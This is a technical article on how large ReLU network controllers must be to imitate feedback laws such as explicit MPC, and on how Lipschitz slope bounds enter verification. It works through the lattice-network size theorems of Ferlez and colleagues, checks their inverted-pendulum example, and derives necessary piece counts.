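# Neural network controllers: how large they must be, and how smoothness assumptions enter their verification

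## Feedback laws, ReLU networks and Lipschitz constants

A neural network controller is a neural network that computes commands for a machine, such as a motor torque or a rudder angle, from measurements of the machine's state. Engineers often train one to imitate an existing controller that is too slow or needs too much memory for the onboard hardware. The imitation is rarely exact, and a wrong command can carry a machine out of its safe range. Researchers therefore study how large a network must be to follow the original closely enough, and how to prove that a particular trained network does. Much of this work relies on a smoothness assumption, usually that a single number bounds how fast the command changes as the state changes.

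### Feedback laws and model predictive control

The state x is a list of numbers, typically positions and speeds, that describes the machine at one moment. The command u is what the machine's actuators receive, and a feedback law gives u as a function of x. Control engineers call the machine the plant. The plant and controller acting on each other form the closed loop, and the path of its states is a trajectory.

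Model predictive control (MPC) is a popular source of feedback laws because it respects limits on commands and states. At every time step, an MPC controller uses a model of the plant to predict a few steps ahead (the horizon) from the current state, finds the lowest-cost sequence of commands that satisfies the limits, and applies the first command. In linear MPC, the model gives the next state as x⁺ = Ax + Bu, the cost is quadratic, and the limits are linear inequalities. The hardware must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and *A Neural Network Architecture to Learn Explicit MPC Controllers from Data* (2019) names time limits and safety regulations as obstacles to this.

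The structure of linear MPC allows explicit formulas to replace the optimisation. The smallest possible case (own example) has one state, the plant x⁺ = x + u, the limit |u| ≤ 1, a horizon of one step and the cost (x⁺)² + u². Without the limit, the best command is −x/2. With the limit, it is still −x/2 for |x| ≤ 2, but it is +1 for x below −2 and −1 for x above 2. The controller therefore consists of three formulas, each valid on its own interval.

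In *Automatic Generation of Explicit Quadratic Programming Solvers*, Schaller, Arnström and colleagues (2025) derive the same result for any number of states. At the optimum, each inequality is either active, meaning that it holds with equality, or has some slack. Fixing which inequalities are active turns the optimality conditions into linear equations, whose solution is an affine function of the state (linear plus a constant). The remaining conditions are linear inequalities in the state. They define a polyhedron, the critical region, on which this affine function is optimal. With m inequalities there are 2ᵐ candidate sets of active ones. The small example has two inequalities and therefore four candidates, one of which is impossible because both limits cannot be active at once.

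Explicit MPC computes all non-empty critical regions in advance and stores them as a table. While the machine runs, the controller only looks up the region that contains x and evaluates its formula. In the worst case, the table grows exponentially with the horizon and the number of constraints, but the actual number of regions can stay far below 2ᵐ. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (Li and You, 2026) treats a double integrator (a cart with a position, a speed and a force that pushes it) with a horizon of ten steps. The input limits alone give twenty inequalities, and therefore over a million candidate sets (own calculation), yet the law has 115 critical regions. A table works very well for problems of that size, and Schaller and colleagues report solve times down to hundreds of nanoseconds on a laptop.

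Storing the control law as a table stops working well fairly soon. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, studied two masses on springs, a system with four states, using a horizon of seven steps. They counted 2,317 regions and put the table at 691.9 kB, while their microcontroller had 32 kB of working memory. A network with six hidden layers of six units took up 1.93 kB, about 0.28 per cent of the table (own calculation; the paper's text has 0.23), and on average needed 1.5 per cent longer to bring the masses to rest.

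### How a ReLU network cuts up the state space

A ReLU network consists of layers of units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, that is, max(0, weighted sum plus constant). The output layer adds up what the last units deliver, again with weights and a constant. For the one-state law above, two units are enough:

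u = 1 − max(0, x/2 + 1) + max(0, x/2 − 1).

Below x = −2, both units are off and u = 1. Between −2 and 2, the unit with x/2 + 1 is on and u = −x/2. Above 2, both are on, the x/2 terms cancel, and u = −1. Each unit adds one kink, at the point where its weighted sum changes sign. With two states, a first-layer unit switches along a line, and with n states, along a hyperplane. Units in later layers add boundaries that can bend, because their inputs are already piecewise affine. The boundaries divide the state space into regions called affine pieces. The network equals a single affine function on each piece, and its output is continuous across the boundaries.

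The number of pieces can differ from the number of units and from the number of distinct affine functions. The triangular bump max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2) is zero up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, falls back to zero at x = 2 and stays there (own example). It has three units and four pieces but only three affine functions, since the zero function occurs on both sides. In the plane, three units whose lines cross pairwise at three distinct points make seven pieces.

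Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in the literature. One of their examples is a six-unit network on the plane that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). This function is built from three affine functions, but dividing the plane into convex pieces with the function affine on each piece takes four pieces. Only seven of the 2⁶ = 64 conceivable on/off combinations of the units occur. Five of those fill an area, and the other two fill only a half-line each. They also prove that counting regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no efficient algorithm exists unless a widely held conjecture is false, and for large networks one works with bounds instead.

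Whether one counts pieces or distinct affine functions affects the size of both networks and tables. In *Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Architectures for Control of Nonlinear Systems*, Ferlez, Sun and Shoukry (2020) base the size of their architecture on the number of distinct affine functions and use the number of pieces only as an upper bound on that number. In explicit MPC, as Karg and Lucia point out, two critical regions can share one feedback law, which the table then needs to store only once.

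### Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function F on a set is the smallest K for which

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of points x and y in the set. It is global if the set is the whole domain and local if the set is a part of it. A slope bound is any number that one assumes to be at least as large as the Lipschitz constant of the feedback law. The bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring length, and two are common. The Euclidean norm is the root of the sum of squares. The largest-coordinate norm is the largest absolute value among the entries.

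The linear law u = −(3x₁ + 4x₂) has Lipschitz constant √(3² + 4²) = 5 in the Euclidean norm and 3 + 4 = 7 in the largest-coordinate norm (own calculation). In the second case, increasing both states by 1 is a step of size 1 and changes the command by 7. With several commands, the law is a gain matrix, and its constant is the largest singular value in the Euclidean norm and the largest row sum of absolute values in the largest-coordinate norm. For a continuous piecewise affine law on a convex set, the constant is the largest of these values over all pieces. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2022) prints this formula with the gain matrix transposed. The transposition doesn't change the result in the Euclidean norm, but in the largest-coordinate norm it would give 4 here instead of 7, an unsafe underestimate.

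For a single command, the two constants differ by a factor of at most √n, where n is the number of states. Bounds on network size raise the constant to the power n, so with twelve states a factor of √12 in the constant becomes a factor of about three million in the bound (own calculation). Ferlez and colleagues use the largest-coordinate norm, while Li and You use the Euclidean norm, so a constant from one paper has to be converted before it is used with the other.

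If the command saturates at ±1, the Euclidean constant is still 5, because the slope in the middle strip has not changed. On either saturated side alone, the local constant is 0. On both sides together, without the strip between them, it is 5, because the command changes by 2 across a gap of width 2/5, even though the law is flat at every point of that set. The rule about the largest gain therefore needs a convex set.

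Some feedback laws have no Lipschitz constant. The function √x, for example, has average slope 1/√h between 0 and h, which grows without limit as h shrinks, so it has no Lipschitz constant on an interval that includes zero. On the states x ≥ a, with a > 0, its constant is 1/(2√a). A feedback law could plausibly have this shape, because the maximum speed from which a vehicle can stop within a distance d under constant braking is proportional to √d. Linear MPC never produces such a law, because its laws have finitely many affine pieces.

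### Approximation error, stability and specification

The approximation error is the largest value of ‖u_nn(x) − u(x)‖ over the states considered, where u_nn is the network's command and u is the feedback law's. The effect of an error on the machine depends on the closed loop. In the one-state example, the exact law halves the state at every step once |x| ≤ 2, so every trajectory converges to the origin. If the network's command is 0.1 too high at every state in that range, then x⁺ = x/2 + 0.1, and the state settles at 0.2 instead of 0 (own example).

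Under the exact law the state converges to the origin, but under a network one can often prove only a weaker property, which Fabiani and Goulart call ultimate boundedness: every trajectory from a given starting set enters a small neighbourhood of the origin after finitely many steps and stays there. Li and You saw the difference in simulations of a chain of masses with twelve states. Under two networks trained to a uniform error tolerance, the state came to rest 8 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻⁴ away from the origin. These distances were about the size of the networks' commands at the origin, where the correct command is zero.

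The usual way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, a function v of the state that is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, and that decreases at every step of the closed loop. In the small example, v = x² works. For linear MPC with standard design choices, the optimal cost is itself a Lyapunov function.

A specification is any requirement on the trajectories, such as staying within limits, reaching a target or avoiding an obstacle. Ferlez and colleagues handle very general specifications by sampling the closed loop at fixed intervals and requiring that each step from one sample to the next match a step that the specification allows. The original controller must pass this test with a margin δ, because the network's deviations will use up some or all of it.

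### Five constants that are easy to confuse

Proofs about the closed loop can involve a Lipschitz constant for each of the following objects.

| Lipschitz constant of | It limits the change in | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| the plant | the plant's motion, as state or command changes | following an error from one moment to the next |
| the feedback law | the original controller's command | bounding the size of network that suffices |
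| the network | the network's command | bounding the effect of sensor noise |
| the difference between law and network | the gap between the two commands | extending an error measured at sample points to the states between them |
| the Lyapunov function | the value of v | bounding how much of the decrease an error can cancel |

The plant has two constants, one for changes in the state and one for changes in the command. In Li and You's double integrator they are 1.618 and 1.118. On the set of states considered, the feedback law's constant is 1.412 and the Lyapunov function's is 273. The latter is so large because v grows roughly with the square of the distance from the origin, and the set extends to a distance of 10.95. The size bound for two states scales with the square of the law's constant, so using 273 instead of 1.412 would increase the bound by a factor of about 37,000 (own calculation).

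Confusion between the Lipschitz constants of the feedback law, the network and their difference is harder to notice. Suppose a network equals the law −x/2 plus a fine zigzag of height 0.001 and slope 3 (own example). The approximation error is only 0.001, but the Lipschitz constants are 0.5 for the law, 3 for the difference and 3.5 for the network. A bound on the law's slope therefore does not bound the slope of a network trained to imitate it, even when the approximation error is small.

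### A priori bounds and a posteriori verification

An a priori size bound is a theorem that some network of a stated size meets the requirement, and it holds before any network is trained. Ferlez and colleagues, for instance, need only a slope bound for the feedback law, constants of the plant and the margin of the specification, not a formula for the law. Such a theorem does not guarantee that training will find the network. A posteriori verification takes one trained network and tries to prove that it meets the requirement. If the proof fails, the network may be too small or just badly trained, and the failure does not show which.

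For the double integrator, Li and You calculated a network size from their theorem and also trained a far smaller network. For an error tolerance of 3.9 × 10⁻³, one choice of width and depth that the theorem permits has about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The network they trained has three hidden layers of eight units, with 177 parameters in total. They checked it with mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems with some yes-or-no variables. Here those variables record whether each unit is on or off, so the program represents the network exactly. The largest deviation from the training target (the MPC law, held slightly inside the input limits) was at most 1.43 × 10⁻⁵, well within a tolerance stricter than the theorem's. The theorem covers the worst case, and Li and You themselves call the size conservative.

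The comparison leaves out that the small network's certificate relied on the explicit law, with its 115 regions. For the chain of masses with twelve states and three inputs, Li and You found the explicit law impractical to compute, so they measured the error on 300,000 test states, which gives an estimate, not a proof. The theorem does not help there either, because it would require width times depth to exceed 10³² (own calculation from their constants).

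Sampling can still support a statistical claim. Karg and Lucia simulated their two four-state examples from tens of thousands of starting states and concluded, with more than 99.9 per cent confidence, that a trajectory starting within a certain ellipsoid respects all limits with a probability of at least 97 per cent. This result applies to starting states drawn at random, so there may still be particular states from which the controller fails every time.

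## How many affine pieces suffice when only a slope bound is known

The size theorem of Ferlez and colleagues uses a bound K on the slope of an otherwise unknown feedback law, a few constants of the plant, and the margin δ with which the law meets its specification. The proof first shows that a small enough command error moves the plant by less than δ between two samples, so the specification still holds. It then shows that, on a fine enough grid, a piecewise affine function can approximate any law with slope at most K to within this error.

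### What the theorem assumes

The plant runs in continuous time, and its state x changes at the rate ẋ = f(x, u) under the command u. The constants Kₓ and Kᵤ limit how much ẋ changes when x or u changes, respectively, and V is the largest value of ‖f(x, u)‖, the plant's top speed. All three use the largest-coordinate norm. The states considered form a bounded set X, whose extent is the side length of the smallest axis-aligned cube containing it.

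The theorem requires that some feedback law with the following properties exists:

- Its Lipschitz constant is at most K.
- It meets the specification with margin δ when one looks at the plant every τ seconds.
- It keeps the plant in X with room to spare. A trajectory that starts within δ of the edge of X is at least δ away from the edge τ seconds later, and a trajectory that starts further in never comes closer than δ.

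With margin δ, a permitted move from one sample to the next remains permitted if its end point shifts by up to δ in any direction. The network's errors don't build up from sample to sample, because each comparison starts from the state that the network's closed loop has actually reached. Only the drift within one period has to stay within δ. The specification doesn't cover motion between samples. Since the plant can move at most Vτ in one period, a designer who wants it to avoid an obstacle at all times can enlarge the obstacle by Vτ (own remark).

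Under these premises, some choice of weights lets a network of a stated size meet the same specification, though possibly with no margin. Ferlez and colleagues acknowledge that proving a suitable law exists may require knowing f. Once that is established, the theorem uses only the constants.

### How a command error becomes a drift

The proof divides the allowed command error μ into three equal parts. It sets a length η = μ/(6K), so that the law changes by at most μ/3 between two states 2η apart, and a sampling period τ = η/V, so that the plant moves at most η in one period.

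Suppose the plant runs twice from the same state x, once under the law and once under a network that approximates the law to within μ/3. Both trajectories stay within η of x, so the law's command along each stays within μ/3 of its command at x. The network adds an error of at most μ/3, so the commands in the two runs differ by at most μ at every moment of the period.

Let d(t) be the distance between the two trajectories. The difference in commands pushes them apart at a rate of at most Kᵤμ, and the distance that already exists grows at a rate of at most Kₓd. Together this gives

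d(t) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ (Kₓ d(s) + Kᵤ μ) ds.

The unknown d stands on both sides. The Grönwall inequality, a standard result about such bounds, removes it from the right-hand side:

d(τ) ≤ Kᵤ · μ · τ · e^(Kₓτ).

The theorem requires a μ that makes this drift smaller than δ. The network's next sample then lies within δ of the law's next sample, and the specification permits the move. The law's next sample is also at least δ from the edge of X, so the network's sample is still in X and the same argument applies to the next step.

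This argument relies on the short sampling period, which keeps both trajectories near their common starting point. It does not use the network's slope, which can be much larger than the law's.

### Covering the state space with pieces

In the second half of the proof, Ferlez and colleagues cover X with a grid of cubes of side η. Inside each cube they place a slightly smaller one, on which the approximating function is constant and equal to the law's value at the centre. The function must also be continuous across the gaps between these smaller cubes.

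With two states, the gaps are strips between neighbouring plateaus and small squares where four plateaus meet. The function interpolates linearly across each strip, which takes one affine piece. Each corner of a small square has a different plateau value, and in general no single affine function fits all four. The construction therefore assigns their average to the square's midpoint and interpolates linearly between the midpoint and the boundary, which makes four triangles. In higher dimensions, it fills in the edges first, then the faces, then the cubes, in the same way. A gap that separates plateaus along k directions takes 2^(k−1) · k! pieces. For k = 3, the midpoint of a small cube connects to four triangles on each of six faces, giving 24 pieces.

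In every gap, the function's values lie between the lowest and highest of the surrounding plateau values. Each plateau value is the control law's value at a centre at most 2η away, so the approximation error is at most μ/3, as the first half requires. The centres are in fact less than η away, so the proof would still hold with grid cells twice as wide and the same sampling period, which would divide the count by 2ⁿ (own calculation).

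For n states and m commands, the count is

N = m · n! · (Σ 2^(2k−1)/(n−k)!) · (extent/η)ⁿ,

where the sum runs over k from 1 to n. The last factor is the number of cubes in the grid, and the factors n! and Σ together are the number of pieces per cube. With two states, each square of the grid touches four strips with one piece each and four small squares with four pieces each, which makes 20. The factor is 246 for three states and about 1.9 million for six (own calculation). Ferlez and colleagues describe this as an over-count, since neighbouring cubes share their gaps.

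The positions of the pieces depend on K, μ and X, and the construction uses the law only for its values at the centres. The same number of pieces therefore suffices for every law with slope at most K.

### The lattice of minima and maxima

To turn the piecewise affine function into a network, Ferlez and colleagues use a result that two of them proved in earlier work on linear MPC. A two-level lattice network built for N affine functions can represent every continuous piecewise affine function made up of at most N distinct affine functions. The network evaluates all N functions at the current state, takes the minimum within each of several groups of these values, and outputs the maximum of the minima.

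For example, the saturated one-state law equals max(−1, min(1, −x/2)), and the triangular bump, with its three affine functions, equals max(0, min(x, 2 − x)) (both are our own examples). ReLU units can compute these maxima and minima exactly, because max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b) and min(a, b) = b − max(0, b − a). For a longer list, the network takes the maximum or minimum of the entries in pairs, then of the results in pairs, until one value remains.

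A short argument shows why every continuous piecewise affine function has this form (own sketch). We can divide the state space finely enough that no two of the affine functions cross inside a piece. For each piece, we take the set of all affine functions that lie on or above the law there. This set includes the law's own formula on the piece, so the minimum of the set equals the law there.

The maximum of all these minima is never above the law, because no group's minimum exceeds the law at any state. To see this, take a state x in the group's piece and any other state y, and compare the law's graph along the straight line from x to y with the chord that joins the graph's two ends. The graph leaves x on or below the chord, reaches y from on or above it, or crosses it downwards in between. In each case, the affine function that applies there is on or above the law at x and on or below it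 at y. It therefore belongs to the group, so the group's minimum at y is at most the law's value there.

The number of affine functions and the arrangement of minima and maxima are the same for all the control laws that the theorem covers, and only the weights differ. A lattice network with N affine functions has far more than N units, so the number of units has to be calculated separately.

### An inverted pendulum

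Ferlez and colleagues apply the formula to an inverted pendulum, a rod that stands upright on a pivot and falls over unless a motor balances it. The state consists of the angle from upright and the angular velocity, both between −1 and 1, and the command is a torque between −6 and 6. With a mass of 0.5 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a friction coefficient of 2, the angular acceleration is

19.6 sin(angle) − 16 · velocity + 4 cos(angle) · torque.

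The first five columns below are theirs, and the last applies their formula with a slope bound of 4.9 (own calculation).

| μ | Margin δ | Period τ (s) | Grid side η | Pieces N | Pieces if K = 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.8694 | 0.0098 | 0.583 | 235 | 564,480 |
| 0.3 | 0.5287 | 0.0083 | 0.5 | 320 | 768,320 |
| 0.25 | 0.3039 | 0.0069 | 0.417 | 460 | 1,106,381 |
| 0.2 | 0.1610 | 0.0056 | 0.334 | 720 | 1,728,720 |
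| 0.15 | 0.0749 | 0.0042 | 0.25 | 1,280 | 3,073,280 |
| 0.1 | 0.0275 | 0.0028 | 0.167 | 2,880 | 6,914,880 |

They then trained a lattice network with 400 pieces to imitate an expert controller computed by a synthesis tool called Pessoa. The expert's task was to bring the pendulum's velocity within ±0.5 while keeping its angle within ±1, and then to hold it there. The training data were 8,400 pairs of state and command from the expert, spread uniformly over the state set. The network met the specification in both simulated runs shown, which started from an angle of 0.7 and a velocity of 0.5, and from an angle of −0.4 and a velocity of 1.

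Two runs provide little evidence about a whole square of starting states. They also don't test the theorem, which is not about trained networks.

### The slope bound in the example is too small

The printed table does not list K, but η = μ/(6K) gives K = 0.1 in every row (own calculation). With this slope bound, a control law's torque can change by at most 0.2 across the state set, so a constant torque equal to its value at the centre is off by at most 0.1. The permitted error μ/3 is 0.117 in the first row and 0.1 in the second, so a single affine piece would suffice in both, compared with the 235 and 320 pieces listed in the table.

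A law that is almost constant cannot balance this pendulum. To hold it still at angle a, the torque u must cancel gravity, so 19.6 sin(a) + 4 cos(a) · u = 0, which gives u = −4.9 tan(a). This balancing torque changes by at least 4.9 per radian, so a law whose torque changes more slowly can match it at one angle at most. If the pendulum is released at rest slightly to the right of that angle, the torque is too weak and the pendulum moves right. If its velocity ever fell to zero, gravity would push it right again, so it never turns back. It also has no angle further right at which to settle, so it eventually leaves the range. A pendulum released slightly to the left leaves on the left for the same reason.

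The slope bound must therefore be at least 4.9, even for the expert's rather loose task of keeping the angle within ±1. A control law that returns the pendulum to upright from rest at both 0.7 and −0.7 needs an average slope above 5.9 between those angles (own calculation).

The published runs fit this. In the first version of the paper, from April 2020, Ferlez and colleagues plot the run from 0.7 with a torque axis from −6 to 0, an angle axis from 0 to 0.7 and a velocity axis from −0.4 to 0.6. Over these ranges of angle and velocity, a control law with slope 0.1 could change its torque by at most 0.1. The axis limits don't give the exact range of the torque, but a curve that covered a tenth of the torque axis would need a slope of at least 0.6.

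Raising K from 0.1 to 4.9 with the same μ multiplies the number of pieces by 49² = 2,401, so the count in the last row rises from 2,880 to about 6.9 million. With 400 pieces, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.09 for laws with slope 0.1 and at most 4.4 for laws with slope 4.9, on a torque scale that ends at 6 (own calculation). The trained network evidently did better than that in the two runs, but the theorem does not explain why.

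Another premise fails in this example whatever the value of K, because no controller can keep the pendulum inside the square (own calculation). At an angle of 1 and a velocity of 0.5, the angle is growing and the torque acts only on the velocity, so the pendulum leaves the square at once. Even holding it at rest at that angle takes a torque of 7.6, more than the limit of 6. A state set with sloping edges, which excludes fast outward motion near the largest angles, would avoid the problem.

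The margins in the table's δ column are wrong, but the error is harmless because they are larger than the theorem needs. Fitting the drift formula to them gives a Kᵤ of about 67, whereas the torque enters the model with a factor of at most 4 (own calculation).

The April and December 2020 versions contain the same table. Ferlez and Shoukry (2021) extend the theorem in *Assured Neural Network Architectures for Control and Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, but they give no numerical example and so propose no other value for K.

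### What changes when K changes

The factor of 2,401 holds μ fixed, but μ is not something a designer is given. The specification comes with a margin δ, and μ follows from it. For small μ, the exponential in the drift formula is close to 1, and the condition becomes

Kᵤ μ² / (6KV) < δ.

The largest permitted μ then scales as √(Kδ), so the grid side μ/(6K) scales as √(δ/K) and N scales as (K/δ)^(n/2). For two states, N is proportional to K, and the pendulum's count rises only 49-fold, from 2,880 to about 141,000 (own calculation).

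This makes the larger K look less demanding than it is, because the sampling period also shrinks by a factor of seven, from 2.8 to 0.4 milliseconds. A law that tolerates a shift of δ at every sample must then tolerate it seven times as often. If we instead fix the tolerated drift per second, δ/τ, the condition is roughly Kᵤμ < δ/τ. Then μ does not depend on K, and the full factor of 2,401 applies again.

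### A slope bound for an unknown law

The formula requires a value for K even though the law is unknown. If K is too small, as in the pendulum example, no suitable law exists and the theorem is vacuous, yet the formula still returns a plausible number with no sign of the mistake. If K is too large, the result remains correct but the count is larger than necessary. At fixed μ, doubling K multiplies the count by 2ⁿ.

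One reply is to treat K as a design decision. The designer accepts only laws no steeper than K, perhaps because steep laws amplify sensor noise, and then has to show that one of them meets the specification. Physics can supply a lower bound on K, as it does for the pendulum, but that doesn't prove that a suitable law with that slope exists. Proving it more or less requires constructing a controller, at least on paper, which also gives its slope. Estimating K from samples of an existing controller avoids the construction but can give too low a value. Some nonlinear plants, as Ferlez and Shoukry note, have no continuous controller at all, so no value of K works for them.

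The other common objection, which applies to every a priori size bound, is that training may not find the good weights. Ferlez and Shoukry reply that it still matters whether such weights exist, because a safety specification is either met or not. A poor architecture gives a somewhat worse result when a network only has to minimise an average error, but one that is too small to satisfy a specification will fail however it is trained. Their theorem rules out that cause of failure, but it can't show that a smaller architecture would fail, because the count is sufficient but not necessary.

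The network in the proof can also be constructed without training, a possibility missing from the objection (own remark). The approximating function depends on the law only through its values at the grid centres, so anyone who can evaluate the law, for instance by running an MPC solver offline, can compute these values and write down the weights directly. However, for the pendulum with K = 4.9 and μ = 0.1, the grid has 588 squares along each side, so this method needs about 346,000 evaluations, compared with the 8,400 samples in the experiment. With six states, the number of evaluations would make it infeasible.

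### A smaller count from the same slope bound

The 2021 version replaces the plateaus with direct interpolation between grid points. At the corners of each grid cube, the function takes the same values as the control law. Each cube is divided into n! simplices (triangles in the plane, tetrahedra in space) according to the order of the coordinates. In the unit square, one triangle contains the states with x₁ ≤ x₂ and the other contains those with x₁ ≥ x₂. A simplex in n dimensions has n + 1 corners, and exactly one affine function takes given values there. The cuts on opposite faces of a cube match, so the functions on neighbouring cubes agree where the cubes meet. Xiaowu Sun, a co-author of the 2020 paper, had pointed out with an example that fewer pieces suffice.

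For each command, the new count is

N = n! · ⌈extent/η + 2⌉ⁿ, with η = μ/(3K),

where the brackets mean rounding up and μ is now the permitted approximation error itself. The added 2 allows for cubes that stick out over the edge of X. The 2020 formula has no such allowance. In the first row of the pendulum table it implies 3.43 squares along each side, and a grid with four squares needs 320 pieces, not 235 (own calculation).

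| States | Pieces per cube, 2020 | 2020 construction with shared gaps counted once (own count) | Pieces per cube, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 246 | 40 | 6 |
| 6 | 1,893,372 | 37,987 | 720 |

For the pendulum with K = 4.9 and μ = 0.1, the count falls from 6.9 million to 175,232 (own calculation). Better bookkeeping would have achieved part of this reduction, as the third column shows. K is still raised to the power n. With six states, an extent of 2, K = 1 and μ = 0.1, the new formula still gives about 4 × 10¹³ pieces, compared with 6 × 10¹⁸ from the old one (own calculation).

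The shape of X can raise the count further. The grid points must all lie in X, because the control law's values outside X may be meaningless, and together they must cover X. A state set with thin spikes may therefore need a much finer grid than the slope bound alone requires. Ferlez and Shoukry also leave open whether another way of dividing the space, or another kind of network, would be more efficient.

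The designer can now choose the sampling period freely, instead of taking the very short one that the 2020 proof prescribes. In exchange, the slope of the approximating function enters the drift bound, which becomes

Kᵤ · μ · τ · e^((Kₓ + 2KᵤK)τ) < δ.

For the pendulum, Kₓ is about 47, and with K = 4.9 the factor in the exponent is about 86. If the tolerated drift per second stays fixed, the exponential multiplies the number of pieces by about 6 at a period of 0.01 seconds and by about 30 million at 0.1 seconds (own calculation). Being able to choose τ is therefore useful only within a narrow range for a plant this fast.

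The exponent also contains an error. The proof bounds the slope of the approximating function by 3K, so the printed 2K should be at least 3K. With four or more states, even 3K can be too low (own calculation). Along the corners of a simplex, a law with slope K can alternate between 0 and Kη. The interpolating function then has slopes K, −K, K and −K in the four coordinates, and its Lipschitz constant in the largest-coordinate norm is the sum of their absolute values, 4K. A larger constant in the exponent repairs the theorem but requires a smaller μ or a shorter period. The count for a given μ does not change. The 2020 theorem is also unaffected, because its proof never uses the slope of the network.

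### Specifications and plants known only in outline

For both theorems, upper bounds on Kₓ and Kᵤ are enough (the 2020 version also needs V). Poor knowledge of the plant makes the constants and the network larger but does not invalidate the guarantee. Besides stability, a set of permitted moves can encode requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "reach the charging station, then return, and never enter the corridor". The drawback of this generality is that the count depends only on δ, τ and the constants, so a plant that is easy to control gets the same count as one that is hard to control if these numbers agree.

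Ferlez and Shoukry apply the same method to system identification, which means fitting a model of the plant to data. The network now approximates f instead of the feedback law. If its error is at most μ, a controller that meets the specification on the network with margin δ also meets it on the real plant, without margin. An engineer could then design the controller entirely in simulation. The proof again uses the Grönwall inequality to compare two trajectories, now with the same controller but different plants. Since f depends on the command as well as the state, the number of inputs rises to n + m and the count becomes (n + m)! · ⌈extent/η + 2⌉^(n+m), with the extent measured over states and commands together.

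The printed theorem sets η = μ/(3K) here too, where K is the slope bound of the controller. But the network has to approximate f, so the grid should depend on the slope of f instead (own reading). For the pendulum, with an error of 1 in the angular acceleration and K = 4.9, the printed formula gives about 34 million pieces. Using the slope of f in state and torque together, which is about 50, raises the count to about 35 billion (own calculation). The count depends partly on the units, because the torque range of 12 sets the extent for all three inputs, and rescaling the torque would reduce it. The drift condition in the same theorem multiplies μ by Kᵤ, but this factor is unnecessary because an error in f acts on the state directly. The printed condition is therefore too weak for a plant with Kᵤ below 1 (own reading).

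## How many pieces are necessary, and what a bound on curvature saves

The lattice theorem gives a number of pieces that is always enough for a law with a given slope bound, though fewer may suffice. For a law of one state, the minimum number is known to within one piece, and the proof is short.

### One state and a slope bound

Take a law with slope at most K on an interval of length ℓ. Cut the interval into equal cells of width h and join the law's values at the cell ends by straight lines. At a fraction t of the way through a cell, the line mixes the two end values with weights 1 − t and t. The law differs from the left value by at most Kth and from the right value by at most K(1 − t)h, so the error is at most

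(1 − t) · Kth + t · K(1 − t)h = 2Kt(1 − t)h ≤ Kh/2.

Vozmishchev (2026) uses this estimate in *Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions*. If the permitted approximation error is ε, the cells can be 2ε/K wide, so Kℓ/(2ε) pieces, rounded up, suffice.

A triangle wave shows that fewer pieces cannot be guaranteed to suffice (own proof). The wave rises and falls with slope K between −a and a, where a is slightly larger than ε. Each run from trough to peak or back has length 2a/K, so just under Kℓ/(2ε) runs fit into the interval. A continuous function within ε of the wave is positive at every peak and negative at every trough, so it crosses zero on every run. A straight piece cannot cross zero twice, so the function needs at least one piece per run. For a close enough to ε, the number of runs is one less than the number of pieces used by interpolation.

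No two crossings can share an affine function either, because a non-zero affine function of one state has at most one zero. The bound therefore also holds for the number of distinct affine functions, which determines the size of a lattice network.

The argument relies on continuity, which every ReLU network has. If neighbouring pieces could have jumps between them, about half as many would be enough (own calculation). *Adaptive and anisotropic piecewise polynomial approximation* (2011) shows that horizontal steps with jumps also have an error of at most Kh/2 per cell. With only a bound on the slope, a continuous function made of sloping pieces therefore has no better error guarantee than a step function.

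### Several states

With n states, the necessary number of pieces grows as (K/ε)ⁿ. To see this (own proof), place marks on a square grid with a spacing h slightly larger than 4ε/K. Let the command be K times the distance to the nearest mark, in the largest-coordinate norm. This law has slope K and is zero at the marks. Now suppose that one convex piece of the approximating function contains two marks. It also contains the line between them, and we can choose two marks with no other mark in between. Halfway between these two, the law equals Kh/2, which is more than 2ε. The affine function is at most ε at both marks, so it is at most ε halfway, where it would have to exceed ε. Each convex piece therefore contains at most one mark, and the number of pieces is at least about

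(K · extent / (4ε))ⁿ.

This is a bound on the number of pieces, not the number of distinct affine functions. The control law in the proof is the maximum of n triangle waves, one per coordinate, so it has only about 2n · extent/h distinct affine functions, however many pieces they form.

Vozmishchev avoids the distinction by counting bits. In one dimension, he places about K/(4ε) bumps side by side on the unit interval, each slightly taller than 2ε, and switches each one on or off. Any two of the resulting laws differ by more than 2ε somewhere, so no formula can be within ε of both. With N bumps there are 2ᴺ laws, and at least one of them needs a description of N bits or more. For n variables, he proves that the worst case requires on the order of (K/ε)ⁿ bits, plus a term logarithmic in 1/ε, and that this many bits suffice. The constants grow exponentially with n. The bound also applies to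 networks with few affine functions, which must store the information in some other form, such as the grouping of their minima and maxima or the digits of their weights.

### What a curvature bound changes

The triangle wave has sharp corners, and a curvature bound M, which limits the size of the second derivative, excludes it. On a cell of width h, the straight line through the end values then errs by at most Mh²/8. If the law curves in one direction only, it lies entirely on one side of this line. Moving the line towards the law by half the largest gap cuts the error to Mh²/16. The best affine fit achieves Mh²/16 in general, so with separate fits the count is

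ℓ · √(M/(16ε)).

Halving ε now raises the count by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. *Lower Bounds for the Algorithmic Complexity of Learned Indexes* (2026) gives the same two rates in terms of how the error depends on the number of pieces, N. The error falls as 1/N for a law with a slope bound and as 1/N² for one with a continuous second derivative.

The separate fits don't always join up. If the curvature keeps its sign, all the lines can move by the same amount and neighbours still meet, but if it changes sign from cell to cell, one line should move up and the next one down, so they no longer meet. By the same zero-crossing argument as before, a continuous piecewise linear function needs about ℓ · √(M/(8ε)) pieces to approximate a wave of parabolic arcs that bulge alternately up and down (own proof). Plain interpolation achieves that number, so requiring continuity increases the number of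 pieces by at most a factor of √2.

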